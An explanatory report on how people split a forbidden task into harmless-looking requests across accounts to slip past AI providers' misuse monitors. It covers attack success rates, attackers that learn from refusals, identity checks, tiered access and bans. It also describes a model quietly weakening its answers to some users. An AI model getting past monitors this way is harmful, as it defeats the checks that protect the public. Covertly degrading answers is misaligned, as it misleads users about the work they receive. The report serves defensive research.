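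Sun and colleagues also sampled ways between these extremes of dividing the ordinary requests among accounts. With wrongful refusals limited to 1%, the median attack success in one set of 800 samples was 80%, and nine in ten samples fell between 36% and 91%.

It is impossible to tell from public data where a real service falls in this range, because the data do not show which accounts belong to the same person. A specialised service whose customers ask for similar things every week may be close to the favourable end. A general chatbot is probably closer to the unfavourable end, since someone refitting a caravan may ask about a small curtain only once.

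### When the attacker can try again

The father may also reword a refused question or send it from another account. Sun and colleagues extended the formula to allow for this:

ASR = max(0, 1 − β / (d(R − (R − 1)β))).

Here R is the largest number of attempts that anyone makes at one piece, and β is the share of matched benign requests, including repeated ones, that the monitor blocks. The value d is the share it would have to block to stop every task if everyone had only one attempt. It is 0.8% when ordinary users are recognisable regulars, 17.5% when they all appear new, and 5.06% in the median sampled case.

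With d = 0.0506, β = 0.01 and five attempts (R = 5), R − (R − 1)β is 5 − 0.04 = 4.96. Multiplying by d gives 0.251, and 0.01 divided by 0.251 is 0.04, so the attack succeeds 96% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for other cases, all with a 1% limit on wrongful refusals.

| Attempts per piece | Regulars (d = 0.0080) | Median case (d = 0.0506) | Everyone new (d = 0.1754) |
|---|---|---|---|
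| 1 | 0% | 80% | 94% |
| 2 | 37% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 75% | 96% | 99% |
| 16 | 92% | 99% | nearly 100% |

Attacks succeed more often because ordinary users also retry refused requests. If the monitor refuses a caravan owner five times, he accounts for five wrongful refusals instead of one. The 1% limit then covers only about a fifth as many people, so the monitor can't protect each task as often.

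Part of the rise therefore comes from counting requests instead of people. If f is the share of ordinary users who never get an answer, however often they ask, Sun and colleagues' formula becomes

ASR = max(0, 1 − f/d),

and the number of attempts drops out. With f at 1% and d at 0.0506, the attack succeeds 80% of the time whether the attacker may try once or sixteen times. An ideal monitor recognises the curtain question in any wording and can refuse it every time, so retrying gives the father no better chance of slipping past it.

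Real monitors are less consistent, so trying again does help against them. Suppose each attempt at a piece passes with probability r, independently of the others. The chance of obtaining all n pieces is

[1 − (1 − r)^R]^n.

With four pieces and r at 50%, this is 6% for one attempt per piece, 32% for two and 88% for five. An attacker can also learn from refusals. In a simulation, a standard learning algorithm using only whether the monitor allowed or blocked its own requests reached a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who never adapted. The provider cannot learn in the same way, because it cannot tell whether a refusal stopped an attacker or a caravan owner.

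### Ten policies tested on the tasks

To find out how close working monitors come to these limits, Sun and colleagues generated 500 artificial programming tasks in cybersecurity, each with an unauthorised purpose. They used nine to develop their method. Two commercial models refused all of the other 491 when asked directly. A local model with its refusals removed then split each task into pieces for the protected service to answer. For 262 tasks, the answers worked and fitted together. The main set is the 91 tasks for which every piece had at least ten matched benign requests.

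To make the matched requests, the researchers had language models rewrite the attack pieces for harmless settings. They kept a rewrite only if its answer passed the same automatic tests as the answer to the original. They also added 1.5 million ordinary requests, mostly from public ChatGPT conversations. To prevent a monitor from succeeding just by recognising a piece's original wording, they ran the test 64 times and changed which of the matching requests belonged to the attacker.

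A policy qualified if it blocked at most 1% of the matched benign requests and at most 0.5% of the unrelated ones. The researchers set each practical monitor's threshold on one group of tasks and measured the results on others. These results cover 21 test tasks, with one attempt per piece.

| Policy | Attack success | Matched benign requests blocked | Unrelated requests blocked | Within both limits |
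|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Word patterns in the request | 94.61% | 1.32% | 0% | No |
| Harm score for the request | 100% | 0% | 0.50% | Yes |
| Adapted TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Adapted clustering monitor | 100% | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Judge with a running summary | 97.64% | 0.64% | 0.14% | Yes |
| Judge with descriptions of the forbidden tasks | 94.44% | 1.38% | 0% | No |
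| Judge with a list of capabilities | 100% | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Matching requests to known pieces | 93.88% | 1.42% | 0% | No |
| Perfect knowledge of the pieces, one record for all users | 0% | 22.34% | 0% | No |

The best practical monitor within both limits stopped about one attack in 42. The others that qualified stopped none.

These monitors could often recognise the pieces but were poor at predicting which ones an attacker would combine. The researchers tried 1,381 threshold settings on a second set of 23 tasks, from groups of related tasks that were new to the defences. At the median setting, a monitor blocked the attacker's requests only 1.03 times as often as matched benign ones.

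The thresholds also transferred badly to the second set. The judge with a running summary cut attack success there to 2.5%, but it blocked 65% of the matched benign requests. Among the policies that stayed within both limits, attack success was at least 99%. When the researchers chose new thresholds for these tasks, the lowest attack success was 96% with a 1% limit on blocking matched benign requests and 60% with a 10% limit.

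The 97.64% figure is poor evidence about the best monitor a provider could build, because the practical monitors were weaker than they could have been. Four of them relied on a judge model with only 2 billion parameters, which read at most the first 400 characters of each request. Nearly all the matched benign requests began with a background passage longer than that, so the judge never reached their questions. The adapted version of TwinGate read less than 5% of a typical request. Fixing this improved its recognition of the pieces, but it still stopped no attacks within the limits.

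The last row of the table is better evidence because its policy used the researchers' own record of what every request supplied. With one record for the whole service, the policy stopped every attack but blocked 22.34% of the matched benign requests. With a separate record for each account, it blocked no benign requests but stopped no attacks when the attacker used a new account for every piece. A third version was given information about who would combine the answers, and it stopped every attack and blocked no benign requests. All three versions had perfect information about the pieces, so the difference in their results came entirely from whose requests they counted together.

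### How much depends on the assumptions

The proof does not require programming tasks, but the percentages depend on the data, which came from such tasks. Programming tasks divide into pieces that the researchers could check separately with automatic tests. Advice on growing a virus may not divide so cleanly, because a person often has to see the result of one step before knowing what to ask next. Sun and colleagues also count an attack as successful once the attacker holds every piece. They checked in advance that the pieces of the qualifying tasks fitted together, but 229 of the 491 tasks they screened had failed at some stage with no monitor in place.

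The proof also assumes that nothing in an attacker's request distinguishes it from an ordinary one, but real attackers may be careless. The clustering monitor that Brown and colleagues tested relies on the pieces of a task leaving similar traces across accounts. Sun and colleagues examine the case where ordinary users leave the same traces.

The number of such users on a service makes a large difference. When the second set of tasks had only one matched benign request for each attacker request, the judge with a running summary limited attack success to 40% with one attempt per piece, but success rose to 84% with five attempts.

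If hardly anyone else wants the pieces, a provider may decide that full protection is worth refusing some benign requests. In one of Sun and colleagues' traffic mixtures, only 0.061% of benign requests asked for any of the pieces. The policy with perfect knowledge and one record for all users could then stop every one-attempt attack by blocking 0.0155% of all benign requests, or 155 in a million. Sun and colleagues warn that this figure makes the policy look less restrictive than it is, since it still refuses about a quarter of ordinary users' requests for those pieces. That objection is fair if the forbidden task is minor, but if the task is a biological weapon, a provider might reasonably accept those refusals, much as Anthropic did when it withheld Fable 5's answers on dual-use biology.

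The proof assumes that new identities are free. In the second set of tasks, when the monitor blocked nothing and the attacker could try each piece up to five times, the attacker needed about 3.5 requests per task, each from a new identity. At $50 per identity, a task would cost about $170. A charge of this size might deter someone who wanted thousands of accounts, but it would hardly deter someone who wanted one dangerous result.

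The attacker can also wait as long as he likes between requests. Waiting doesn't help him in the theorem, because the ideal monitor keeps a record of every request. It would help him on a real service, because providers delete old logs. The learning attacker, however, depends on a provider that tolerates experiments. Before the final test on the second set, it had observed 2,048 decisions from monitors whose rules did not change. A provider that changed its monitor or suspended accounts after repeated refusals would make such learning harder.

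Accounts may become easier to link as language models improve. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies whether AI agents can match anonymised records to particular people, which used to take expertise and a lot of manual work. *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes researchers whose agents used anonymous online posts to identify people with high precision among tens of thousands of candidates. A handful of comments could reveal where someone lived, their job and their interests.

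A provider could try the same method on its customers' requests, but the evidence may not apply to them. People reveal a lot about themselves in online discussions, while a request for one small function may contain nothing personal. In Sun and colleagues' study, the attacker's own model also wrote the requests, so their style revealed little about the attacker. The method would also intrude on every customer's privacy to find a few attackers.

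### What gets around the result

Sun and colleagues name several kinds of control that their proof does not cover, because these controls either give the provider evidence that is not in the requests or limit what an attacker can do with the answers. They did not test any of these controls.

If the provider could reliably tell that the father owned all three accounts, it could treat his questions as one history. Monitors do much better in that situation, as they did in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* when all the pieces of a task appeared in one conversation.

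No one seems to have replied directly to Sun and colleagues, but La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful result in *Reflections and Fragments* by assuming this kind of linkage. They prove that a monitor limited to a fixed number of recent requests cannot in general be both safe and useful, because the request that makes the latest one dangerous may have come before those. A monitor that keeps a running record, which they call a watchman, can be both under certain conditions.

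The monitor's record can be short. With 20 relevant pieces, an attacker may hold any of 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations, but the monitor can record which one with 20 yes-or-no marks, one per piece. The monitor also does not have to be perfect. If it misses a dangerous request with probability at most δ, an attacker who sends N requests succeeds with probability at most Nδ. If δ is 1% and the attacker sends twelve requests, that probability is at most 12%.

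La Malfa and colleagues treat several attackers working together as one player, whose requests all go into a single history that contains no requests from strangers. They also assume that it is always safe to give a harmless user an answer they need. This assumption fails in the two worlds with identical traffic, because after the same two earlier questions, the photographer needs the answer about lighting, and the same answer would complete the father's theatre. The two theorems are therefore compatible, and the difference between them shows how much depends on whether accounts can be linked.

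Payment requirements, reputation systems and identity checks can make it harder to start again with a clean history or retry a refused request from a new account. Because a small task needs so few accounts, opening even one must be difficult enough to deter misuse.

In the proof, the attacker has a piece as soon as the provider releases it. A provider that runs an agent on its own computers has more control over how the piece is used. It can restrict the agent's tools and permissions, or hold back a result until it has checked how the work was used. It can also see what the agent's code does when it runs, which may not be clear from the requests alone. None of this helps when the piece is an explanation, because the provider cannot control what the father does with instructions for hanging a curtain once he has read them.

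## Identity checks and tiered access

The controls in the previous sections work poorly against the father's second account because the provider learns almost nothing about who opens an account. A know-your-customer check requires evidence that is harder to invent than an email address, such as a passport or a company registration number. The provider can then keep one history for each person, however many accounts that person opens. Escaping that history with a new account becomes harder because it requires another identity. The check can also supply context that a request lacks, such as whether a question about viral proteins comes from a vaccine laboratory.

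A know-your-customer (KYC) check cannot show that two people are working together. If the provider asked the father and his wife for their passports, both would pass, because they are different people.

### One person under many names

In 2002, John Douceur showed why a service needs a trusted source of identity. He studied computer networks with no central operator, where machines can identify each other only by their messages. One machine can therefore pose as many, which Douceur called a Sybil attack.

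Douceur concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, one attacker can always pose as several members of a network under realistic conditions. Suppose each newcomer must solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer one minute. If all newcomers must do this in the same minute, an attacker whose machine is ρ times as powerful as the weakest one allowed in can support at most ⌊ρ⌋ identities (ρ rounded down). If newcomers may join at different times, the attacker can solve one puzzle after another and create as many identities as he likes. Similarly, if the network accepts anyone q members vouch for, an attacker who controls q members can vouch for an unlimited number of others.

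Customers join an AI service at different times, so an attacker can keep opening new accounts, paying any one-off cost each time. Getting several passports is harder because a government has already checked, more or less, that each person gets only one identity. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person can verify only one account or organisation, and further attempts may lead to a block. The rule was looser in April 2025, when Biometric Update reported that one ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, or about four a year.

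A limit of one account per person forces the attacker to find people instead of email addresses. Suppose a task has n pieces and a monitor flags anyone who has collected m of them. Each person can hold m − 1 pieces without a flag, so the attacker needs

⌈n / (m − 1)⌉

people, rounded up. With twelve pieces and a threshold of nine, two people are enough. With a threshold of three, the attacker needs six, but many more ordinary users would collect three pieces by chance. Identity checks therefore help most when the monitor behind them is accurate enough to use a low threshold. They also add a risk that extra email addresses do not, because an accomplice can go to the police.

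### Split deposits and split questions

Banks have dealt with a similar trick for decades. US law requires them to report cash transactions above $10,000, so a customer with $27,000 in cash who wants to avoid a report might deposit $9,000 at each of three branches. This practice, known as structuring, is a crime even if the customer earned the money honestly.

If a bank knows that several cash deposits on one business day are by or for the same person, it has to treat them as a single transaction. The three deposits then come to $27,000, and the bank files a report. If the customer spreads them over three days, no day's total passes the threshold, but the bank also has to watch for suspicious patterns and report those.

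A bank checks identities when people open accounts because it can add up a customer's deposits only if it knows which ones are theirs. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, conclude from this that identity checks and monitoring must be used together. A bank that only checked identities would miss gradual misuse, but without those checks it would not know whom to hold responsible for the misuse its monitoring found.

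The comparison with split bank deposits fails because questions can't be added up. Three deposits of $9,000 make $27,000, but a question about a curtain and a question about buttons have no total. Split deposits are also suspicious in themselves, since few people have an innocent reason to deposit $9,000 at each of three branches in one afternoon, while nearly everyone who uses a chatbot asks it several unrelated questions a week.

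A money launderer usually has to keep coming back, which gives the bank time to notice him. Someone who splits up a harmful task may need only a dozen answers. Banks can also stop a payment or freeze an account, but an AI provider cannot take back an answer. US banks send their reports to one government office, and the law lets them share information about suspected launderers with each other. AI providers would need a similar arrangement to catch someone who asks half his questions at one company and half at another.

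### Proposals for deciding who gets access

Feldman and colleagues apply the banking model to biological design tools, which are AI models that propose new proteins or genomes. They argue that no filter can reliably tell from a design whether it is dangerous, so the company hosting the tool should ask who wants it. Their framework has three tiers, which work together:

1. **Institutional vouching.** A researcher applies through a university, company or other research institution, which confirms the person's identity, role and intended use. The host decides which institutions to trust, and asks more of them for riskier tools. It refuses anyone on government sanctions lists or with a conviction under biological weapons laws.
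2. **Output screening.** Software compares each design with known pathogens and hazardous functions. The host can hold back a worrying design until a person has reviewed it.
3. **Behaviour monitoring.** The host follows each user's activity over time and looks for signs that it no longer fits the stated purpose. Only a person can suspend the user.

The monitor can compare a user's requests with the purpose they stated when they signed up, whereas the monitors in earlier sections had to recognise an attack from the requests alone. A reviewer can easily see why someone developing an influenza vaccine would generate a sequence that resembles a viral protein, but the same sequence calls for a closer look if the user signed up to study mitochondria.

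Vouching brings back Douceur's problem, because one careless or dishonest institution could vouch for any number of people. Feldman and colleagues propose holding the institution responsible for the people it vouches for. If it repeatedly vouched for users who caused trouble, all its researchers could lose access, and hosts would share lists of the people and institutions they had excluded. These penalties should deter a real university more than a front organisation that a government has set up to gain access. Feldman and colleagues accept that their framework is weaker against states.

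Carter covers similar tools in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Her framework, based on interviews with more than 20 experts, also makes access stricter as a tool's risk rises, but it puts more emphasis on fairness. She recommends that platforms publish clear criteria for who counts as a legitimate user and apply them consistently, and that funders offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly.

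In cybersecurity, a related approach called differential access gives priority to the people who defend computer systems. Refusing everyone can leave defenders worse off, since attackers may have access to stolen or open-weight models. A developer promotes low-risk capabilities widely, checks who receives riskier ones, and reserves the most dangerous for a few trusted defenders. It also considers how securely each applicant would handle the model and how many others would benefit. A company whose software runs in thousands of hospitals might get access before a small firm that protects only itself.

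Wybitul proposes access controls for general language models and directly addresses decomposition attacks. The provider sorts answers into categories and sets a check for each. In his example from pathogen biology, anyone can get basic knowledge, but instructions for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an ID check and details of viral surface proteins a biosafety certificate. A commercial ID check costs less than $2 per user, and each user needs it only once.

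A provider can use identity checks to loosen its rules or to tighten them. If it asks for ID only where it would otherwise refuse, it loosens them, and no user is worse off, because anyone who declines would have been refused anyway. But a split task consists of requests that the provider already answers, so the attacker never reaches the check. To stop the attacker, the provider has to tighten its rules by asking for ID before it answers questions that it now answers without it.

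Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens, a much cruder rule than the one he recommends, would affect 0.85% of queries. On a service with ten million queries a day, that is 85,000, although users who had already verified would notice nothing. This burden seems reasonable for pathogens. It would be much greater for programming, where Sun and colleagues found that ordinary users and attackers want the same pieces. A list of dangerous subjects would also omit topics that look harmless, such as small curtains.

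### What providers check now

The main providers use identity checks to loosen restrictions for approved users, and these schemes have grown quickly. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that only about 40 organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was opening its own cybersecurity models more widely. Anthropic later extended its programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, and individuals can now apply for some access.

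Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Claude Fable 5.2 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 is for customers the company has vetted. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and the difference came from tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Most scientists would hardly notice a gap that small, but it affects the few whose work looks dangerous. The virologist with 40 questions a day could apply for Mythos through Anthropic's separate programme for life scientists.

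Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers for security work. OpenAI has two, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes an equivalent program that serves a chosen group of cloud customers, government agencies and security partners.

| Scheme | Who can apply | What the provider checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
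| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID or business registration, security work, account security | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | All of that, plus proof of a genuine testing team and stricter security | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development, for up to 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | An in-depth review with the US government | Tests of systems such as power grids, for up to 25 users |
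| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity, intended use, risk; a hardware security key for individuals | Fewer refusals from some models, such as GPT-6 Sol |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Identity, intended use, risk, security capabilities | Fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Google Fairwind | Organisations | Security history and record of ethical conduct | Gemini models for cyber defence |

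Anthropic and OpenAI both do a basic identity check using an original government photo ID, and may ask for a selfie to compare with it. Higher tiers require evidence of what the applicant does. A security firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access with a recognised testing accreditation. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report or client reference. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team Access decisions.

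In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI also asks organisations for a research purpose that fits their mission and proof that the applicant may act on their behalf. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a separate family of life sciences models, GPT-Rosalind, has two tiers, one for everyday work and one for frontier research. Organisations in the everyday tier need a further review to move to the frontier tier.

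All three companies try to prevent approved customers from passing their access on. OpenAI forbids customers from using it in products for outside customers. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* limits it to internal security teams and requires organisations to track what their employees do. Anthropic approves some outside services, but not yet any product whose users can write their own prompts. Without such rules, thousands of strangers could use the model through one verified company's account, as with the tutoring service.

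People without approval can benefit from the restricted models indirectly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes tools that run the model in the background and give users only a finished product, such as a list of suggested software fixes. Users can't ask the model questions, so they have much less opportunity to collect the pieces of a harmful task.

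These checks mostly don't apply to ordinary accounts. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company asks users for ID only occasionally, and Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks for a few uses. The schemes can stop a split task only if the standard model refuses at least one necessary piece. That is plausible for virology, where Anthropic's default is strict, but the father could still open a second account and ask about lighting.

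### Legal duties to check customers

US companies may not do business with people or organisations on the government's sanctions lists, so they need to screen names. The US has come closest to a broader duty in cloud computing. A January 2021 executive order told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, because hackers abroad had been renting American servers. The department proposed detailed rules three years later, but they had not taken effect more than a year after that. They were also written for people who rent computing power to run their own software, which chatbot users do not do.

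Export controls give the US government a more direct way to restrict a model. In 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw Mythos 5 temporarily, and restored access for a set of US organisations after the government approved. A company can comply with such controls only if it knows who its customers are.

US biosecurity rules go further, and Feldman and colleagues treat them as a precedent. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government, which also runs security assessments of the people who will handle them. In a 2024 framework, the federal government asks companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders and verify customers. Feldman and colleagues argue that if society checks who orders the DNA, it should also check who uses the AI tools that design it.

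The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies with the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, but not to identify their customers. A 2025 code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, gives limiting access to vetted users as one example of a safeguard. European data protection law, however, lets a company collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, so a provider that wanted every user's passport would have to explain why less information would not be enough.

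### Borrowed identities and trusted insiders

An ID check establishes who was in front of the camera at the time, but not who uses the account afterwards. A criminal might steal a verified account or pay its owner to share it, and the provider would then attribute the criminal's requests to the owner.

Providers have started to ask approved users for stronger account security. OpenAI requires individuals in its Daybreak programme to register a physical security key whose secret cannot be copied to another device. They must also register a second sign-in method, which can be a passkey stored on a phone or computer. An owner may therefore be able to rent out the account without handing over the physical key. Anthropic requires approved organisations to replace the digital keys their software uses at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. Anthropic has also hired outside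 firms to look for leaked credentials on black markets.

These measures make a false identity more expensive but not impossible to obtain, and the total cost depends on how often the provider forces the attacker to replace it.

An insider can pass identity checks under their real name. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who would have passed any of the checks above. OpenAI asks organisations in its biology programme to confirm that they have controls against insiders, such as background checks where appropriate, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person in charge of insider risk. The organisations must also report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Feldman and colleagues rely on behaviour monitoring, but concede that it may not detect an insider who works slowly and carefully.

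Monitoring is more practical in a small group. Suppose a provider gives 10,000 verified professionals access to a restricted model, and one of them is an attacker. A monitor with Magnet's false positive rate of about 3.6% would wrongly flag about 360 of them, compared with about 36,000 among a million anonymous accounts. If attackers are equally common in both groups, the share of correct flags would be the same, but a team could review 360 cases, compare each with the person's stated work and phone the employer. Anthropic's programme requires data retention by default to allow this kind of monitoring.

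### Who the checks leave out

Identity checks favour people who work for established organisations in rich countries. Individuals can apply only for the lowest cybersecurity tier at Anthropic and OpenAI, so an independent researcher cannot get the access that a testing firm's employees have, however good her work is. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. GPT-Rosalind has been available to eligible organisations worldwide since September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), but the plan for academic laboratories is open only to US universities.

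Some applicants may be rejected for reasons they cannot change. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the company's criteria, which include an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the organisation to give up its access. That concern is sensible for some governments, but an honest hospital security team can be rejected because of where the hospital is.

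Feldman and colleagues would let an institution sponsor an outsider and take responsibility for her. They also argue that people without an institution have little reason to use the most dangerous biological tools, since nearly all serious work with them needs a laboratory. This argument is more convincing for designing genomes than for cybersecurity, where bug bounty hunters, who find flaws in other companies' software for a reward, need only a computer. Wybitul suggests manual approval for researchers in countries that do not issue the usual certificates. That would help if the provider hired enough people to read the applications.

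Checks also go wrong. OpenAI removed Daybreak Blue access from some individuals because of a technical error in its verification process, apologised, and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic offers a form for people who have used up their verification attempts, and rejected applicants to its cybersecurity programme can reapply after seven days.

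Users who pass an identity check still lose some anonymity. Wybitul warns that linking real names to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks. Someone may not ask about an illness or a violent partner if their passport is attached to the account. Anthropic leaves the ID images with Persona, which runs its checks, and consults them only when it needs to, for instance in an appeal. In *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, Forrester expects identity checks to make it easier to track users accurately, but also to drive some customers away. Both effects come from tying accounts to real identities, so a provider that wants one history per person has to find a way to get it without collecting everyone's name.

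### Proving uniqueness without a name

Cryptographers have a possible solution in which a trusted issuer, such as a government office, checks each person once and gives them a single digital credential. The person can then prove to any service that they hold one without revealing who they are. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues named these personhood credentials in a 2024 paper.

One version works as follows. The father's credential contains a secret number k. When he signs up with a service whose name is s, the credential calculates a pseudonym

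P = F(k, s),

where F is a function whose results look random to anyone who does not know k. The credential also produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the service that the issuer approved k without revealing k itself.

If the father opens a second account with the same provider, k and s stay the same, so P does too, and the provider can link the two histories. With a different provider, s changes, which changes P, so the two companies cannot find him by comparing their lists. The credential could also prove a single fact about its holder, such as that she has a biosafety certificate, which would let the virologist ask her questions without giving her name.

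This privacy would prevent a provider that discovered a serious attack from telling the police who was behind it, unless the issuer kept a way to reveal the name, and then users would have to trust the issuer not to abuse it. The separate pseudonyms also prevent providers from noticing a task spread over several companies. People could still lend or sell their credentials, and the father's wife would have one of her own. The scheme depends on the issuer giving each person only one credential, so it moves the Sybil problem to the issuer without solving it.

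Governments may soon issue something similar. EU law requires member states to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026 that support pseudonyms and can prove single facts such as age. Anthropic and OpenAI do not accept digital IDs for their identity checks, so for now Europeans with a wallet still have to show a physical ID on camera.

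## Throttling, suspension and bans after suspicious use

An identity check makes an account harder to replace, but that matters only if the provider closes the old one. Once a monitor flags an account, the provider must decide how much access to remove, usually before it knows whether the owner is an attacker or a legitimate researcher, such as a virologist.

### From closer monitoring to a police report

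According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an account that reaches a set level of biological or cybersecurity risk may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter refusals, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or withdraw the most advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities. In more serious cases, it suspends or bans the account.

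The same response can cost an attacker and a wrongly suspected user very different amounts.

| Response | Cost to an attacker | Cost to a wrongly suspected user |
|---|---|---|
| Slower service | Time, unless other accounts are open | Time, perhaps without knowing why |
| Stricter refusals or a weaker model | Any pieces that only the stronger model supplies | Worse answers, or none, on sensitive subjects |
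| Warning | Almost nothing, and it reveals that the provider has noticed | Worry, and perhaps questions left unasked |
| Temporary suspension | A delay on one account | Interrupted work |
| Ban | The price of another account | The account and any product that depends on it |
| Report to the authorities | Possibly arrest | Possibly an investigation |

A ban is hardest on businesses. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on violations across their whole account, so a few pupils' misuse could lead to a warning for an entire tutoring service. OpenAI can act against one pupil rather than the whole service if the service labels its requests by end user.

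Reports to the authorities are the only response that a new account cannot undo. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. That count does not cover weapons or hacking, so it cannot show how often a split task leads to a report. A few harmless-looking questions would also be poor evidence to take to the police.

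### Slowing a suspect in secret

A provider can also slow a suspected user's answers, or make them useless or wrong, without telling the user. The Frontier Model Forum calls this tar pitting. An open refusal may prompt an attacker to try a less visible method, whereas an attacker who trusts a wrong answer may lose weeks. A legitimate researcher who asks for the same things may also lose weeks.

Anthropic tried something similar with Claude Fable 5, but based it on a request's subject rather than an account's history. Fortune (2026) reported that the model would quietly weaken its answers about cutting-edge AI development, a policy Anthropic had disclosed in a 319-page document. Researchers and developers objected within hours. Anthropic soon switched to openly passing such requests to Claude Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model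 we’ve ever seen*. The open version also made mistakes, at first rerouting even the question "What is protein?"

Users of Fable 5 and 5.1 now see a notice when the model changes, and can switch back. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* adds that, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, the company charges for some requests it blocks before the model has answered. The charge applies to requests involving biology, AI development or attempts to copy the model, where Anthropic's false positive rates are lowest. It makes repeated probing more expensive, but doesn't affect an attacker whose harmless-looking requests all pass the filter.

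### The price of another account

Suppose an account lasts k requests on average before a ban, and a replacement costs a. Then N requests cost about

a × N / k.

An attacker who needs 1,200 requests for a project and pays $50 per account must buy 200 accounts, for $10,000, if each account lasts six requests. If each lasts 600 requests, the attacker needs only two, for $100. A 12-request task would cost $100 in the first case and $50 in the second. A ban affects that task only if it comes before the twelfth request.

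k depends on the monitor. If the monitor flags each request independently with probability q, and the provider bans an account at the third flag, then k is 3/q on average. The table applies this formula to flag rates from earlier sections. These rates come from different filters and subjects, so the comparison is rough.

| What the attacker sends | Requests flagged | Requests before a ban | Cost of 1,200 requests |
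|---|---|---|---|
| Automated jailbreaks (Glukhov and colleagues) | 19% | 16 | $3,750 |
| Pieces of split questions (Glukhov and colleagues) | 5.7% | 53 | $1,150 |
| Pieces of agent tasks (Kothamasu and colleagues) | 3% | 100 | $600 |
| Pieces that look like ordinary traffic (Anthropic's classifier) | 0.05% | 6,000 | $50 |

Splitting a task therefore makes bans less of an obstacle, especially when the pieces blend in with ordinary requests. The provider could ban at the first flag instead of the third, which would cut the average number of requests an account can send before a ban to a third. But an ordinary user who sends the same requests would be banned just as quickly. At a flag rate of 3%, a virologist who asks 40 questions a day would reach her third flag, on average, halfway through her third day.

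Bans set the attacker back more if the provider can link accounts, since one flag can then close the whole group. A monitor that recognises a forbidden task from several harmless-looking pieces would also lower k more for the attacker than for everyone else. A provider with neither account linking nor such a monitor can raise only a, by requiring identity checks or payment.

### Catching one request in a hundred

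Against a long project, even a weak monitor might be enough. The attacker has to get every request past it, while the provider needs to catch only one to ban the attacker and alert the police. If the monitor catches each request with probability q, the chance of catching at least one of N is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

Suppose a provider can afford to have people check the most suspicious 0.1% of requests to a model with advanced biology knowledge. If each of a skilled attacker's requests has a 5% chance of being checked, an attacker who needs 100 requests gets caught 99.4% of the time. The last column of the table covers the case where the attacker's requests look no more suspicious than anyone else's, so the monitor selects only 0.1% of them.

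| Requests needed | Caught if q is 5% | Caught if q is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 46% | 1% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 10% |
| 1,200 | Nearly 100% | 70% |

A well-split task belongs in the last column, where the reviewer would still see one harmless question and would have to recognise it as part of a harmful task.

The argument also assumes that each request has an independent chance of being caught. An attacker who finds a wording that always gets past the monitor can reuse it for every request. A provider could test for this by asking biologists and language model experts to get 50 varied forbidden requests through without detection. Being caught must also have lasting consequences, which requires the provider to know who the customer is.

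The risk also grows with the number of attackers. If there are 200 and each has a 99.4% chance of being caught, there is about a 70% chance that at least one gets through. The provider could adopt a rule for the whole service, such as closing it or paying for much more human review when more than three police investigations are open.

OpenAI reasons similarly about biological weapons in the Astra system card. It worries less about a single answer getting past one layer of defence, because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps. It therefore relies on refusals, blocks and bans to make that help harder to get. OpenAI also counts split tasks among the cybersecurity threats.

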